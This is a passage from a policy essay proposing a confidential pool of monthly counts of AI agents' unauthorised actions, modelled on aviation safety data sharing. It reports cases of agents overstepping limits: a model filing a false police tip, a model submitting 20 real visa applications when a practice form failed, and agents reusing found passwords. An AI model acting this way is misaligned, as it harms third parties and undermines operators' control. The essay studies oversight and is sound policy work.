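Companies may also fear leaks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a study of government AI safety institutes, warns that an institute could damage its relationship with companies by giving foreign counterparts test results for unreleased models, because the results might reach competitors. A monthly rate of unauthorised actions is less sensitive, though Larkfield might disagree.

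The government agency that receives the data doesn't have to be a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, lists whether to use a regulator among the choices that designers face. In October 2026 the US government set up voluntary channels through which AI companies can report incidents and near misses to NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. None of the three regulates AI developers. But the same month, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If voluntary and compulsory reports went to the same officials, companies might be as cautious about making voluntary reports as compulsory ones.

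A reporting deadline also has no effect on incidents a company hasn't noticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. A company that had to count unauthorised actions every month might find such an incident sooner, whoever received the count.

### A sketch of a neutral pool

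A shared pool suits counts of routine activity better than reports of serious incidents. If an agent injures someone or breaks into a hospital's records, the authorities need the company's name at once. For ordinary sessions, a pool could borrow most of its rules from ASIAS and change the ones that have worked badly.

Each month, companies would send the keeper their numbers of sessions, tool calls and unauthorised actions, sorted by model version and by how the agent got approval. They would not send prompts or commands. The keeper would apply one definition of "unauthorised" to every company, including a short list of actions that always count as violations, so that Larkfield couldn't improve its rate by widening its agents' permissions. It would also check samples of the logs on the companies' premises.

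Several groups have proposed keepers for incident data rather than routine counts. MITRE (2024) compared its AI Incident Sharing initiative with ASIAS, which it also runs. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE then considers the person's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives the protected data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes insurers, who could add decades of claims data from similar risks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI security, and warns that it would need clear governance and proven value to keep leading developers involved.

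The most detailed plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from an alliance of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system as an example and promises that no single company would control SAFE's findings. Members would send a confidential report within four business days and keep prompts, tool calls and permissions as evidence, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent "is the flight recorder". SAFE's records would therefore reveal much more than pooled counts, but under its draft, members don't seem to be asked how many sessions went well.

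MITRE has the most relevant experience of these candidates, and unlike insurers it doesn't set anyone's premiums.

A board of developers, deployers, company engineers, outside researchers and public officials would oversee the keeper. Unlike the PARTS board, it would not need consensus. It would choose the monthly statistics and set their publication dates in advance, and a majority could approve further studies. SAFE's draft would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". Observer status might reassure companies, but officials and researchers with votes could object if the industry tried to suppress a finding.

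Members could use the data to find hazards, compare themselves with the pool and check whether a remedy worked. They could not use the comparisons in advertising, and insurers could not use them to set premiums. Regulators could not base a penalty on a company's submission, and courts could not order anyone to hand it over in a lawsuit. Those two protections would need a new law, and SAFE's draft has no equivalent. Courts and investigators could still demand the company's ordinary logs.

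A company would lose protection if it falsified its counts, concealed a crime, or knew that an agent was causing harm and left it running. It would still have to count events that nobody intended. SAFE's draft has a similar rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." For example, the company would have to report an agent's actions even if the agent took them because it mistook a real website for a simulation.

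The pool would also need a rule in case Larkfield ignored its private warning. If a company's rate stayed above three times the median for three months and the company had no credible plan to reduce it, the keeper could give its name and rate to the regulator. The median in the example is 2, so the limit would be 6. The multiple and the time period are arbitrary, but companies would know before joining when the keeper could share their figures with the regulator.

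| Group | What it would see |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data | Its own rates beside the pooled rates |
| Other members | Pooled rates and the results of studies |
| The keeper | Each company's counts, and samples of logs during checks |
| The regulator | Pooled rates and studies, plus a company's name and rate under the exceptions |
| Approved researchers | Answers to their own questions about the data, after the keeper has checked that they don't identify a company |
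| The public | Pooled rates, definitions, a list of members, and the share of agent activity that the pool covers |

This would give a regulator's staff the national trends that most FAA inspectors never saw. It would also create a duty to act. Whoever controlled the cause of a problem would have 90 days to answer publicly, as the FAA does when it receives a recommendation from the NTSB. If agents from several companies kept using passwords they had found in shared files, the keeper might ask developers to train their models not to do this and deployers to store passwords elsewhere. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, similarly recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that someone check that they have fixed them.

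### What the public wouldn't learn

Users still couldn't get the figure they most need from the pool. A hospital choosing an agent would want to know which product was Larkfield's. Voters would find it harder to judge whether the government was too lenient, and most researchers couldn't check the keeper's work. Outsiders already have trouble evaluating private cooperation between AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how leading developers had implemented or used their agreement to share safety information.

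Aviation's secrecy has had similar critics. AVweb's *FOQA*, a legal column from before the FAA's 2001 rule, covers the airlines' and pilots' legal fears but also argues that many FAA penalties are necessary and that lawsuits after crashes have made airlines more careful. The collision near Washington later showed that warnings can build up in confidential databases without anyone acting on them.

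Defenders of confidentiality can reply that outsiders don't have the figures now, so a pooled rate would be an improvement. Near misses are especially likely to stay hidden. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell predicts that they will be SAFE's most valuable reports, because nobody publishes a case in which an agent tests a boundary and fails. The defenders' reply is convincing only while companies would otherwise keep the data secret. Once a measure proved reliable, a law could require each company to publish its own rate, and the pool could concentrate on newer or more sensitive measures.

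The board would also have to decide whether members could publish their own rates. If the five safer companies did, anyone could subtract their 10,000 events from the total of 30,000 to find that Larkfield had 20,000. A ban would protect Larkfield, but the public could then learn less about individual companies than it could without a pool. Allowing publication therefore seems better, even though a company like Larkfield might refuse to join.

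Independent researchers can provide evidence that companies don't control, but they face legal risks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers don't report the flaws they find in AI systems, or tell only one of the affected developers. It calls for legal protection for good-faith research and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report on to everyone affected. These measures would be useful with or without a pool of shared agent data.

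### Companies with no licence to lose

The FAA could give up using flight data as evidence because it had other ways to control airlines. An airline needs a certificate to operate, and an inspector can ride in its cockpits. AI developers generally don't need a licence to release an agent, so a regulator that promised not to use their data might lose the best evidence it had.

In the United States, the government would give up few penalties that it could impose today by granting immunity. According to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an agent escaping its limits has clearly met the threshold for a report under state law. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to apply when an agent acts by itself. Immunity would therefore do little to attract companies. American developers may care more about protection from lawsuits, but that is harder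 to justify because their customers and victims would bear the losses.

The best reply is to protect the submitted data but not the conduct it describes. Regulators could still inspect companies, read their ordinary logs and punish any violations they found. GovAI recommends independently investigating serious incidents and near misses, and trialling safe harbours (limited legal protection) for companies that report early and candidly. A legislature could combine the two by offering a safe harbour only to companies that agree to outside investigations. The case for protecting companies' data from regulators would be weak if nobody had the power to inspect those companies.

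Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might supply some of the missing discipline. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to launch their body without government oversight. Without independent supervision, it would be a poor substitute for a licence.

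### Engineers in place of pilots

Much of the protection aviation gives to safety data exists so that pilots will speak freely. An AI agent has no career to lose, and the software around it can log its actions without its cooperation. Agent logs are therefore more like flight recordings than pilots' reports. A law could probably require companies to keep and analyse them, as European law does for flight data.

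A log rarely shows why an agent had the access it misused. An engineer might know that a manager postponed a security review, or might have given the agent a password with broad access to meet a deadline. Engineers need protection to report such things, much as pilots do. A trusted person at the company could collect their reports and remove their names before anyone else read them, and the company could agree not to punish honest mistakes.

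Two of AVweb's warnings about pilots also apply to AI engineers. The first is that unions can negotiate protection from an employer, but pilots without a union would have to rely on company policy. Most AI engineers have no union. The second is that a ban on using flight data against pilots might also stop them from using it to prove their innocence. If a company blames an engineer for an agent's action, the engineer should be able to use the log in their defence.

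The need for candour therefore justifies confidentiality for what engineers say, but not for counts that software produces automatically. The case for keeping those counts private depends mostly on competition and lawsuits.

### Rivals who compete on ability

Airlines mostly don't compete on safety, but AI companies compete on how much their agents can do alone. Customers would learn something about the product from its rate of unauthorised actions. The self-driving car employees in *My Precious Crash Data* saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for much the same reason.

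The new proposals for cooperation already divide the industry into camps. The alliance behind SAFE launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against those three companies' idea for a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If each camp pooled its data separately, neither could publish a rate for the whole industry, and each company's figures would be easier to identify because each pool would have fewer members.

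Companies could begin with data that reveals little, as carmakers did in PARTS. A monthly count doesn't show how a model works, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that much information about AI incidents should be less sensitive than reports of cyberattacks. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE. That is encouraging, but companies that don't object to SAFE may still refuse to share their data.

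Money might persuade some of them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting system and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Larkfield would then lose money if it left after a bad month. It could still avoid the deposit by never joining, so full coverage might require a law that makes large developers take part.

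### Harm that someone intended

Flight data monitoring deals mainly with honest errors, but people also use AI agents to steal and deceive. An agent that obeys a criminal may never exceed its permissions, so a count of unauthorised actions would miss the crime.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance for the new federal reporting channels, separates the two problems. It defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. Actions that follow an attacker's hidden instructions don't count as uninstructed. Hoefer describes a case in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had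 told it to do that. If the model had filed them because of instructions hidden in a web page, they would have been the result of an attack.

A pool should count both outside attacks and agents' own errors, and label them separately. Companies can't always tell the two apart, and if the pool ignored attacks, a company could lower its incident rate by blaming its agents' errors on outsiders.

Some misuse would leave no record with any member. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. Ansari found a related weakness in methods for governing AI models after training. Of 20 methods,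 15 already had commercial technology behind them, but they were ready only for cases where the deployer cooperated and the user had limited capabilities.

Counting errors is still useful despite these gaps. But airlines don't rely on flight data monitoring to stop hijackers, and AI companies likewise need a separate, faster way to warn potential victims of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely, usable warnings to reach the right people. A pool that publishes monthly rates can't provide such warnings, and a low rate of unauthorised actions wouldn't show that criminals had stopped using the same agents.
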